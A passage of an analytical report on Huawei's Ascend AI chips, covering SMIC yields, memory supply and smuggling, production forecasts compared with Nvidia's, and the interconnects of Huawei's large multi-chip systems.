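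Smaller dies shift some of the difficulty to packaging, because a package with more dies has more ways to fail. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. In March 2026, TechInsights argued in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* that low yields on large dies made N+3 unviable for data-centre chips. Two months later, it suggested in *The $100 Billion Question* that smaller dies with advanced packaging, the approach Huawei took with the 950, could give reasonable yields and large volumes.

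### What SMIC's yields may be

Published estimates for Huawei's AI dies in 2025 run from 20% to 40%:

- **20%.** An unnamed source told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 dies on each wafer of Ascend 910Bs were fully functional. The 910C contains two of these dies.
- **About 30%.** Two banks arrived at this figure: Mizuho, in an analyst's note about Nvidia that Wccftech quoted, and Morgan Stanley, in a forecast of SMIC's revenue described in Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Morgan Stanley expected 70% by 2027.
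- **Nearly 40%.** The Financial Times reported this for the 910C in February 2025, citing two anonymous people. Tsai and Li, in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, add that Huawei was aiming for 60%.

CSIS's sources rejected the 40% figure. CSIS suggests it may include dies that work at reduced performance, which Huawei's customers have little interest in buying. Bloomberg separately reported a yield of roughly 20% on Cambricon's largest dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

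Converting the yield estimates into defect densities makes them easier to compare with TSMC's. CSIS gives a defect-free yield of 41.5% for Nvidia's chips when they moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. The last row uses the A100's area of 826 mm², on the assumption that CSIS's figure refers to that chip. The other rows use the area of the 910B's die.

| Estimate | Yield | Implied defects per cm² | Implied yield of a 400 mm² die |
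|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2025 | 20% | 0.24 | 38% |
| Mizuho and Morgan Stanley, 2025 | 30% | 0.18 | 49% |
| Financial Times, 2025 | 40% | 0.14 | 58% |
| Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 | 70% | 0.05 | 81% |
| TSMC, 2020 | 41.5% | 0.11 | 65% |

CSIS's figure implies a yield of about 72% for a die the size of the Kirin 9020, close to the top of the 50–70% range that CSIS gives for SMIC's phone chips. Morgan Stanley's forecast would require SMIC to have half as many defects in 2027 as TSMC had in 2020. The forecast is either very optimistic or includes partly working dies.

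SMIC's yields have some room to improve. CSIS blames the low yields partly on a shortage of American inspection and measurement tools, and partly on low production, which gives engineers less to learn from. By early 2025, SMIC had obtained more of these tools from two smaller Chinese chipmakers and a Huawei factory. But foreign suppliers are reluctant to maintain SMIC's machines and spare parts are scarce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*. The Huawei and Cambricon estimates are all for SMIC's older N+2 process, so the yield of the Ascend 950 on N+3 could differ considerably.

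Huawei could make many chips even with low yields. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and better nodes at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If Huawei received 20,000 of these wafers a month, got 23 Ascend 950s from each and lost a quarter of the chips in packaging, it would have about four million a year. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds in 2026, because memory is scarcer than logic dies.

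Chip designers other than Huawei have less access to SMIC. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that manufacturing capacity constrains China's effort to replace Nvidia more immediately than design does. Huawei has the most influence over SMIC, according to CSIS, so its rivals probably feel the shortage first. They may get some relief from Hua Hong, another Chinese contract chipmaker. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction.

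### The dies that TSMC made

The 910C is weak evidence of SMIC's manufacturing ability, because TSMC made many of its logic dies. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC silicon inside the chip. Huawei had ordered the dies through shell companies. Tom's Hardware reports in *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* that TSMC stopped shipping to the intermediaries and opened an investigation after it and TechInsights discovered the scheme.

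US government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, while McGuire puts the number at nearly three million. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, which would have required about 1.9 million dies, allowing for a 20% loss in packaging. TSMC could therefore have supplied all of them on either count. SMIC must have made some, since CSIS's source could describe its yields, but Huawei's sales up to 2025 don't show how many. The Kirin 9030 is better evidence of what SMIC can do, but the Ascend 950 is a harder test because the Kirin's die is only about 140 mm².

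The United States has since made the scheme harder to repeat. US rules presume that a logic chip made on an advanced node is a restricted data-centre chip, and a foundry or packaging company must overcome that presumption before it can ship the chip freely. A January 2025 rule limited that option largely to approved companies.

The November 2026 rule, which the National Law Review summarises, removes two of the remaining ways for designers from China and several other groups of countries to overcome the presumption. These designers must now generally obtain approval or authorisation. The rule also covers designers from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it applies to the location of both the designer and its ultimate parent. Shipping an advanced data-centre chip for an unapproved designer now requires a licence, whatever the destination.

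An unknown Chinese design firm would therefore need approval even if nobody suspected a link to Huawei. A front company could still avoid this requirement if it hid its ownership well and was based in a country outside the listed groups.

### Stacking logic

Huawei's long-term plan is to compensate for SMIC's limited transistor density by stacking circuits vertically. In May 2026, Huawei's He Tingbo said the company would match the performance of the industry's 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031, according to Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026). Epoch AI interprets this as a target for transistor density. It expects such a chip to be less power-efficient than a true 1.4-nanometre chip, with a lower yield and a higher cost.

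The technique, which Huawei calls LogicFolding, splits a block of logic between two dies and bonds them face to face. Hybrid bonding joins the copper pads on the two dies directly, without solder, which allows far more connections between them. A signal that would have crossed one die on a long wire can instead take a short vertical connection to the other. Since the slowest path sets a chip's clock speed, shortening that path can make the chip faster.

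*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* reports that the first folded chip is the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a phone that Huawei launched on 1 October. Huawei says folding raises density by 54%, from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. It also says the chip can either use 41% less power, when running at 2.5 gigahertz and a lower voltage, or reach a 13% higher peak clock speed at full voltage.

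Huawei's densities are also hard to compare with those of a single-layer process, because they count the transistors in both layers against the area of one. Ahmad and Wagner counted the same way for the MI450X, an AMD chip due in 2026, and got 460 million transistors per square millimetre. On their measure, Huawei's roadmap reaches only 295 million in 2031.

An AI chip is much harder to fold than a phone processor. It draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip, and a stack traps heat. Yield is also lower if a factory bonds whole wafers together, because it cannot discard the bad dies first and a stack works only if both dies happen to be good. At Epoch AI's assumed defect density, about half of the stacks would work with Kirin-sized dies, 12% with 400 mm² dies and under 2% with 800 mm² dies. Bonding individually tested dies would avoid this problem.

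China has some advantages in stacking chips. It has a large packaging industry, and its memory manufacturer YMTC already uses hybrid bonding. US controls don't cover most bonding equipment, but they do restrict some of the tools for making vertical connections through silicon, which matter more for stacks of three or more layers. Huawei intends to practise on several generations of phone chips before it folds the Ascend 990 in 2030.

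Nvidia is likely to stack logic two years earlier. Its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly use stacked dies made on TSMC's A16 process. Epoch AI calculates that if both layers use A16, Feynman will have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, against about 137 million for the unfolded Ascend 970 of the same year. Nvidia's density advantage would then grow from about two times to nearly four. Huawei's phone-chip roadmap reaches 292 million in 2030, and a first folded Ascend of that density would still be less than 60% as dense as Feynman.

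## Memory supply and the number of chips made

To estimate a company's total output of computing power, analysts multiply the number of each kind of chip it makes by that chip's performance and add the results.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

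These totals imply that the average Ascend chip made in 2026 equals 0.59 H100s and the average Nvidia chip equals 3.9 H100s. Nvidia's average is well below Rubin's 8.8 because most of its 2026 chips are still Blackwells.

### Why memory limits Huawei

Huawei has had more logic dies than it could use. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that SMIC would make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that Huawei lacked the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to finish them all. Chinese trade negotiators seem to have seen the same bottleneck. They asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask it to restore access to TSMC or lithography machines.

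The dies in HBM are DRAM, the same basic kind of memory that computers and phones use. To make a stack, a manufacturer produces unusually large and demanding DRAM dies, runs vertical connections through them and bonds eight or more on top of one another. Dies can fail at the first stage, and whole stacks can crack, warp or overheat at the last. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, put CXMT's yield at 35% for the dies and 70% for the stacking when it makes eight-layer HBM3. Multiplying the two gives an overall yield of about 25%. (The generations, from oldest to newest, are HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4.)

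CXMT also has a commercial reason to make little HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide memory shortage has made ordinary DRAM more profitable. CXMT earned an operating margin of about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory, and the prospectus for its stock-market listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 CXMT used only 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM. They expect this to rise to 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028, partly because they assume the Chinese government will press CXMT to make more HBM.

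Chinese chipmakers would struggle to buy HBM abroad even without the US controls, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would have little to spare. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025.

### The stock of foreign memory

The United States announced its controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Chinese buyers had expected the controls for months. By SemiAnalysis's count, Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million.

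Epoch AI estimates how much of this stock Huawei had left at the start of 2026. Its calculation, converted here from gigabytes to stacks, runs as follows:

1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. The finished chips contain 6.1 million stacks. If a fifth of chips fail in packaging, Huawei used up about 7.6 million.
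3. That leaves 2.8 million stacks. At eight per chip, and with the same packaging losses, they are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Epoch AI raises the last figure to 430,000 because it thinks Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025 and so saved some of the stock.

The leftover stacks also explain why Huawei is still making the 910C. They are mostly 16-gigabyte HBM2E, which doesn't fit the 950DT. Even its smaller version needs four 24-gigabyte stacks of a faster generation.

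### Slower memory in the Ascend 950PR

Huawei also responded by designing a chip, the 950PR, that probably needs no HBM. Huawei says the chip uses a proprietary HBM called HiBL 1.0, but Epoch AI thinks this memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. A purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and in early 2026 CXMT was producing a lot of LPDDR but very little HBM.

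The 950PR has the same 128 gigabytes of memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth. The lower bandwidth slows prefill relatively little, because prefill depends mostly on arithmetic speed. Huawei can then keep its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which it designed for decode and training.

In 2025 SemiAnalysis argued that this slower memory was unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Buyers either disagreed or had no better choice. By spring 2026 China's largest technology companies were mainly ordering the 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), and Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 that year.

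### Where the memory for 2026 comes from

The table shows how Epoch AI arrives at 1.5 million chips. The last column is each count multiplied by the chip's H100-equivalents. Its total differs slightly from Epoch AI's because of rounding.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
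| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

About a third of the chips use foreign HBM, and they provide more than 40% of the computing power. Chips with Chinese-made HBM provide only about 14%.

The two rows for the 950DT are the least certain. Epoch AI inferred the amount of smuggled memory from unusually high revenue at two distributors, and calls the result highly speculative. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM would need almost a million working stacks, but Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. XMC has been building an HBM line since early 2024, and nobody has confirmed any output from it. That has little effect on the estimate, since Epoch AI's assumptions imply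 that XMC supplies only about 28,000 of the 240,000 chips.

Huawei has been slow to deliver the 950DT. Eric Xu said recently that the company was still testing the large systems built from it and expected to supply them in volume around the end of the year, according to *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026) on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Some customers who ordered Ascend chips in October and November will wait until the second half of 2027. Epoch AI's figure of 320,000 is for chips made, so it could still be right if many of them reach customers in 2027.

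Huawei's forecast of about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026 is another check on how many chips it will make. At the start of the year a 950PR cost roughly 60,000 yuan and a 910C about 90,000, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. At those prices, the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in about $12.5 billion, without counting any 950DTs. Large customers may pay less, and Huawei keeps some chips for its own cloud service, so the forecast and Epoch AI's estimate don't necessarily conflict. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, and the revenue forecast makes a total well above that unlikely.

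### What CXMT can make

CXMT is moving to HBM3E before its yields are high enough to make this profitable. In August 2026 The Information reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities and planned to expand in 2027. Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon were reportedly testing the memory with their chips (The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*). In late October, two people told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of the output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. The two also said that the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests and would cost more than foreign HBM3E (The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*).

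At a yield of 25%, CXMT has to process almost three times as many wafers as SK Hynix to get the same number of good stacks. Still, Wang and colleagues had estimated a 25% yield for the older HBM3 and expected lower yields for taller and newer stacks. If the October figures are accurate, CXMT is doing slightly better than they predicted.

Huawei is also designing its own HBM. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), the advance programme of a 2027 chip conference describes a Huawei memory with a 4,096-bit connection, twice as wide as HBM4's and four times as wide as HBM3E's. A stack's bandwidth is the width of its connection multiplied by the speed of each data line, so a wide connection allows relatively slow DRAM to provide high bandwidth. To deliver 2.4 TB/s, a 4,096-bit stack needs about 4.7 billion bits per second on each line, while a 2,048-bit stack needs 9.4 billion.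 Four of the 4,096-bit stacks at that bandwidth would supply the 9.6 TB/s that Huawei plans for the Ascend 960, although the company hasn't said that the 960 will use this design.

The drawback is lower yield, because Huawei bonds five whole wafers on top of a control chip and bad dies end up in the stacks, as they can in folded logic. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, 59% of five-layer stacks would work (0.9⁵), and at 80% the share would fall to 33%. The design also doesn't add DRAM capacity, and Huawei hasn't disclosed who makes its memory.

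Huawei seems to doubt that Chinese memory supply will be sufficient in 2027. The Information reports that Huawei has told some customers the Ascend 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves (summarised in Stan, 2026, *HBM smuggling*). This is hard to reconcile with Huawei's plan to use its own HBM in the 960, unless it can get only a small amount. The report relies largely on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules.

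### How the shortage changes by 2028

Epoch AI also estimates Huawei's potential output using only Chinese HBM. This excludes the 950PR, the foreign stock and smuggled memory, so it covers a much smaller output than the 880,000 H100-equivalents above. Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of the uncertainty range, Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times as large.

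The calculation starts from wafer forecasts by SemiAnalysis, Wang and colleagues' firm. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each year's forecast level only at the end of that year, and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. These two assumptions cut the estimate for 2026 by three quarters. Epoch AI also assumes that Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028.

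Epoch AI then splits Nvidia's advantage in total computing power into its advantage in usable HBM, which already accounts for yield, and its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that HBM. Multiplying the two gives the total advantage.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei using Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
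| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

In 2026, Huawei's shortage of memory accounts for most of the gap. By 2028, its memory supply as a share of Nvidia's would be almost seven times as large, but the total gap would only halve because Nvidia would get much more computing power out of each gigabyte. More memory would still help Huawei, but it would no longer be enough without faster chips.

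The ninefold figure depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia puts in each Rubin Ultra, which it may not have decided yet. Epoch AI assumes that the chip will perform 38 quadrillion FP4 operations per second with 256 gigabytes of memory, or about 148 trillion per gigabyte. The Ascend 960 performs 4 quadrillion with 288 gigabytes, or about 14 trillion per gigabyte. If Nvidia gave Rubin Ultra the full terabyte mentioned in early reports, its per-gigabyte advantage over the 960 would fall from almost eleven times to less than three. Nvidia could also make only a quarter as many of these chips from the same memory, so their total computing power would fall too.

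Huawei could also put less memory on each chip. It would then need more logic dies for every gigabyte, and SMIC's output could become the new limit.

### Two scenarios in which Huawei gets far more memory

Epoch AI tests its conclusion with an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Chinese manufacturers process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of the year and use 30% of them for HBM. One published estimate is much lower, at 1.4 million wafers a month. In the scenario, China would have 18 times as much HBM wafer capacity as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei's chip in 2030 is the Ascend 980, with 16 quadrillion FP4 operations per second and 384 gigabytes of memory. Huawei hasn't published specifications for the 980, so both numbers are guesses based on the pace of improvement in its earlier chips.

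Under these assumptions, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or roughly 3 to 4.5 million chips. This is 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Nvidia's output will probably grow between 2028 and 2030, so comparing both companies in 2030 would put Huawei further behind.

In the other scenario, Huawei obtains ten times as much smuggled HBM in 2028 as Chinese manufacturers could supply to it. Its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that this memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per gigabyte, and considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

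Recent prices make Epoch AI's scenario even less plausible. Stan reports that a broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack of 24 or 36 gigabytes, the price is $110 to $170 per gigabyte, and the memory in the scenario would cost at least $300 billion.

Smuggling on a smaller scale could still matter a great deal inside China. Smuggled HBM equal to the domestic supply would double the number of Ascend chips with HBM, but it would raise Huawei's 2028 output only from about 1% of Nvidia's to 2%.

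### How earlier production forecasts fared

Forecasts of how many AI chips Huawei would make in 2025 differed by a factor of four. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, as Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* quotes him as saying that production capacity would be "at or below 200,000".

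In December 2025, McGuire collected several forecasts of Huawei's chip output. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips, and he used 400,000 as his median. He also calculated an "aggressive" case of 800,000, which he thought most analysts would consider too high. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's output for the year at 800,000.

McGuire says SemiAnalysis forecast 200,000 to 300,000 chips for 2025, but SemiAnalysis's September 2025 article gives 805,000 for that year. The article's figure of 250,000 to 300,000 is for 2026 and covers only chips with memory from CXMT. McGuire may have mistaken the 2026 forecast for a 2025 one.

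| Source | Date of estimate | Ascend chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 805,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, as quoted by McGuire | December 2025 | 200,000–300,000 |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | December 2025 | 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 |

Epoch AI's figure is also an estimate, and it uses SemiAnalysis's count of stockpiled memory, so the two aren't independent. Huawei's revenue is better evidence against the lowest forecasts. The company earned about $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Spread over 200,000 chips, that would be $37,500 each, almost three times the price of a 910C at the start of 2026. Spread over 800,000, it would be about $9,400 each, which is plausible for a mixture of 910Cs and cheaper, older chips.

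The low forecasts are closer to what China could have made alone. Analysts who counted Huawei's stock of foreign dies and memory made more accurate forecasts. CSIS's sources said in March 2025 that Huawei held enough TSMC dies for a million 910Cs before packaging losses, and enough HBM for more than a year of production (TrendForce, 2025). Since a quarter of the chips were lost in packaging, the dies would yield 750,000 finished 910Cs.

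SemiAnalysis made a different mistake about 2026. Its estimate of how many chips Chinese HBM could support was close to Epoch AI's later one, but it assumed that Huawei would keep making chips that need HBM, and so concluded that Huawei couldn't make even a million chips in total without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is higher mainly because half of those chips are 950PRs, which use slower memory. Epoch AI's forecast of 1% for 2028 covers only one source of memory, so it could also be too low if Huawei finds another substitute.

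These errors did little to change the comparison with Nvidia. McGuire calculated that 800,000 chips gave Huawei about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025; by the same method, 200,000 would have given it a little over 1%. A fourfold error matters when estimating how many chips Chinese companies can buy, but Nvidia's lead is about twentyfold or more with either figure. McGuire also calculated that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, it would produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

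The comparison will be more sensitive to such errors if Chinese memory production grows as fast as Epoch AI's optimistic scenario assumes. Nvidia's output in 2028 is only about seven times what Huawei would produce in 2030 in that scenario. If Huawei produced four times as much as the scenario projects, it would reach more than half of Nvidia's 2028 level, but the scenario already assumes more DRAM capacity than analysts expect.

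## Joining many weaker chips into one system

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. How well this works depends on the links between the chips, because a chip waiting for data does no useful work.

### Why a large model depends on fast links

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At eight bits each, they take up 671 gigabytes. An Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone fill more than five chips, and each user's conversation needs memory too. The model calculates in layers, and chips that share a layer have to exchange results before the next one can start, so one slow link can delay the whole group.

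Traffic between chips depends on how developers divide the work. As Zuo, Lin and colleagues explain in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper from Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, traffic is modest if each group of chips has its own copy of the model or its own set of layers. Splitting a single layer across chips requires frequent exchanges with very little delay.

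Developers therefore try to keep each layer inside one scale-up domain, where the links are fastest. In Nvidia's GB300 rack, which holds 72 B300 chips, each chip can send 900 GB/s to the others but only 100 GB/s outside the rack.

### Nvidia's rack and Huawei's larger systems

The bandwidths below are from Epoch AI and are for traffic in one direction. The companies usually advertise the total for both directions, which is twice as high.

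| System | Chips | Bandwidth per chip (TB/s) | Can every chip reach every other at full speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (Ascend 910C) | 384 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD (Ascend 950DT) | Up to 8,192 | 1.0 | No |

The CloudMatrix 384 fills 16 racks, 12 with chips and four with network switches. The switches are non-blocking, meaning they have enough capacity for all 384 chips to send at full speed at once. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth falls by less than 3% when data moves from one group of eight chips to another.

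The CloudMatrix 384 performs 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 180 quadrillion for a rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips, the first Blackwell version of the NVL72. It also has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). The Nvidia rack has the advantage in 4-bit arithmetic, which the 910C doesn't support. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* gives the Nvidia rack's 4-bit speed as 1,440 quadrillion operations per second. This is probably the sparse figure, but even half of it is more than twice the CloudMatrix's 16-bit speed.

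A full Huawei Atlas 950 system occupies about 160 cabinets and close to 1,000 square metres, according to TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026). Its 8,192 chips can perform about 16,400 quadrillion FP4 operations per second, about the same as six and a half racks of Nvidia's Rubin chips.

Huawei has not shown a full system in public. The version it displayed in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (2026). It has about 80% of the FP4 speed of a single Rubin rack.

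Huawei says the Atlas 950 is already in large-scale commercial use (Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows*, 2026), but Tom's Hardware could not establish which configuration customers are using. Huawei's cloud business planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters from 30 September in China and from 30 November abroad, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). If Epoch AI is right about production, all the 950DTs made in 2026 would fill only 39 full systems.

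The older design is more common. Huawei says customers have deployed more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C (TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). If each had 384 chips, that would be at least 384,000 910Cs, which is consistent with Epoch AI's production estimates.

When Huawei announced the Atlas 950 and its successor in September 2025, it predicted they would remain the world's most powerful systems of their kind for years. Nvidia may overtake at least the Atlas 950. It plans a 576-chip domain for Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI now expects in 2028. If each chip performs 38 quadrillion FP4 operations per second, as Epoch AI assumes, the system would reach about 21,900 quadrillion. That is a third more than a full Atlas 950, with one-fourteenth as many chips.

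### Where a large domain helps: spreading out a model's experts

Many recent language models, including DeepSeek-R1, use a mixture-of-experts design. Their layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek-R1 picks eight of 256 experts in each such layer.

Zuo and colleagues ran the decode stage of DeepSeek-R1 on 160 Ascend 910Cs, which contain 320 logic dies. They put one expert on each die and used the 64 spare dies for copies of busy experts and of an expert that every token uses. For each token, the layer then works as follows:

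1. The die handling the token chooses eight experts.
2. It compresses its intermediate result to about 7.5 kilobytes and sends it to the dies that hold those experts.
3. Each expert does its calculation and returns a result of about 14 kilobytes, and the first die combines the eight results.

With one expert per die, no expert has to wait for another on the same die to finish. Each die also has fewer parameters to store and read, which leaves more memory for users' conversations. Both effects help compensate for a weak chip, as long as the exchanges between dies are fast.

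Sending the tokens out took 152 microseconds on 256 dies, and returning the results took 149. The same steps took 194 and 360 microseconds on 256 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. But the H800s communicated over a slower network outside their scale-up domains, so the test shows the benefit of a large domain rather than an advantage over Nvidia's 72-chip rack.

With the experts spread across 256 dies instead of 8, the bandwidth each die achieved when sending tokens fell from 71 to 54 GB/s, little more than a quarter of what its links can carry. Zuo and colleagues call this a bottleneck in their current software.

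An 8,192-chip domain is far larger than one copy of a model like Kimi K3 needs. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 896 experts. With one expert per die, the experts would fit on 448 two-die chips, less than half of the 1,024-chip system Huawei displayed.

### Where distance slows the system down

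The Atlas 950 has 64 chips in each rack, 16 racks (1,024 chips) in each pod, and eight pods joined by another layer of switches. *UB-Mesh* (2025), Huawei's paper on the network design, describes a system in which chips forward traffic for one another and data can take paths of different lengths. Neighbouring chips have short, direct connections, but data for a distant chip shares links with other traffic.

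The 1 TB/s in the table is therefore the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. A distant chip may receive it much more slowly. If developers spread a model's experts evenly over all eight pods during training, seven-eighths of the messages would leave the pod they started in. If the links between pods could carry only a quarter of what the chips can send, each exchange would take about three and a half times as long as on a non-blocking network (⅞ ÷ ¼). But if developers arranged the experts so that only a tenth of the messages left the pod, those links would not slow the exchange.

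The quarter in this example is a guess. According to Epoch AI, Huawei does not publish the two figures needed to assess the real system. These are the bisection bandwidth, which is the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other, and the bandwidth between particular pairs of chips. Huawei advertises a total of 16.3 million GB/s, but this is only the sum of what all the chips can send and receive. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a delay of 200 nanoseconds for one step through the network and as little as 3 microseconds overall, but these figures don't show what happens when the network is busy.

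The design can still work with uneven bandwidth. Google also links up to 9,216 of its AI chips in a network where speed depends on location, and Nvidia's customers see bandwidth fall by a factor of nine when a job outgrows one rack. If Huawei's links between pods can carry more than a tenth of what its chips send, each Ascend will have more long-distance bandwidth than a B300 has outside its rack. However, Nvidia's customers need long-distance links less, because the 72 B300s in one rack can do as much FP4 arithmetic as 486 Ascend 950s.

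### Electricity, optical parts and failures

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses around 560 kilowatts, according to heise online, or about 1.5 kilowatts per chip including the network and other equipment. Patel and colleagues estimate that this is 4.1 times the power of a GB200 rack. The Huawei system needs about 2.5 times as much electricity as the rack per 16-bit operation, and 1.9 times as much power for the same memory bandwidth.

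The Ascend 950DT may be more efficient. Cunningham estimates, by modelling the hardware rather than measuring it, that in inference it uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300 and a third as much as the 910C. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, so any parity with Nvidia may not last.

Some of the CloudMatrix's power goes to its optical links. Copper cables work only over short distances at these speeds, so a domain spread over 16 racks needs transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 of them, or 18 per chip, while Nvidia uses copper throughout its 72-chip domain. Nvidia announced a 256-chip optical system in 2022 but never put it into production. Patel and colleagues say it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

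More parts also mean more failures. If 1% of transceivers failed each year, a CloudMatrix 384 would lose more than one a week. The actual rate is unknown. Huawei says it has reduced daily training failures by 70%, but Cunningham notes that the company doesn't say how many there were before.

### Whether cheap electricity compensates

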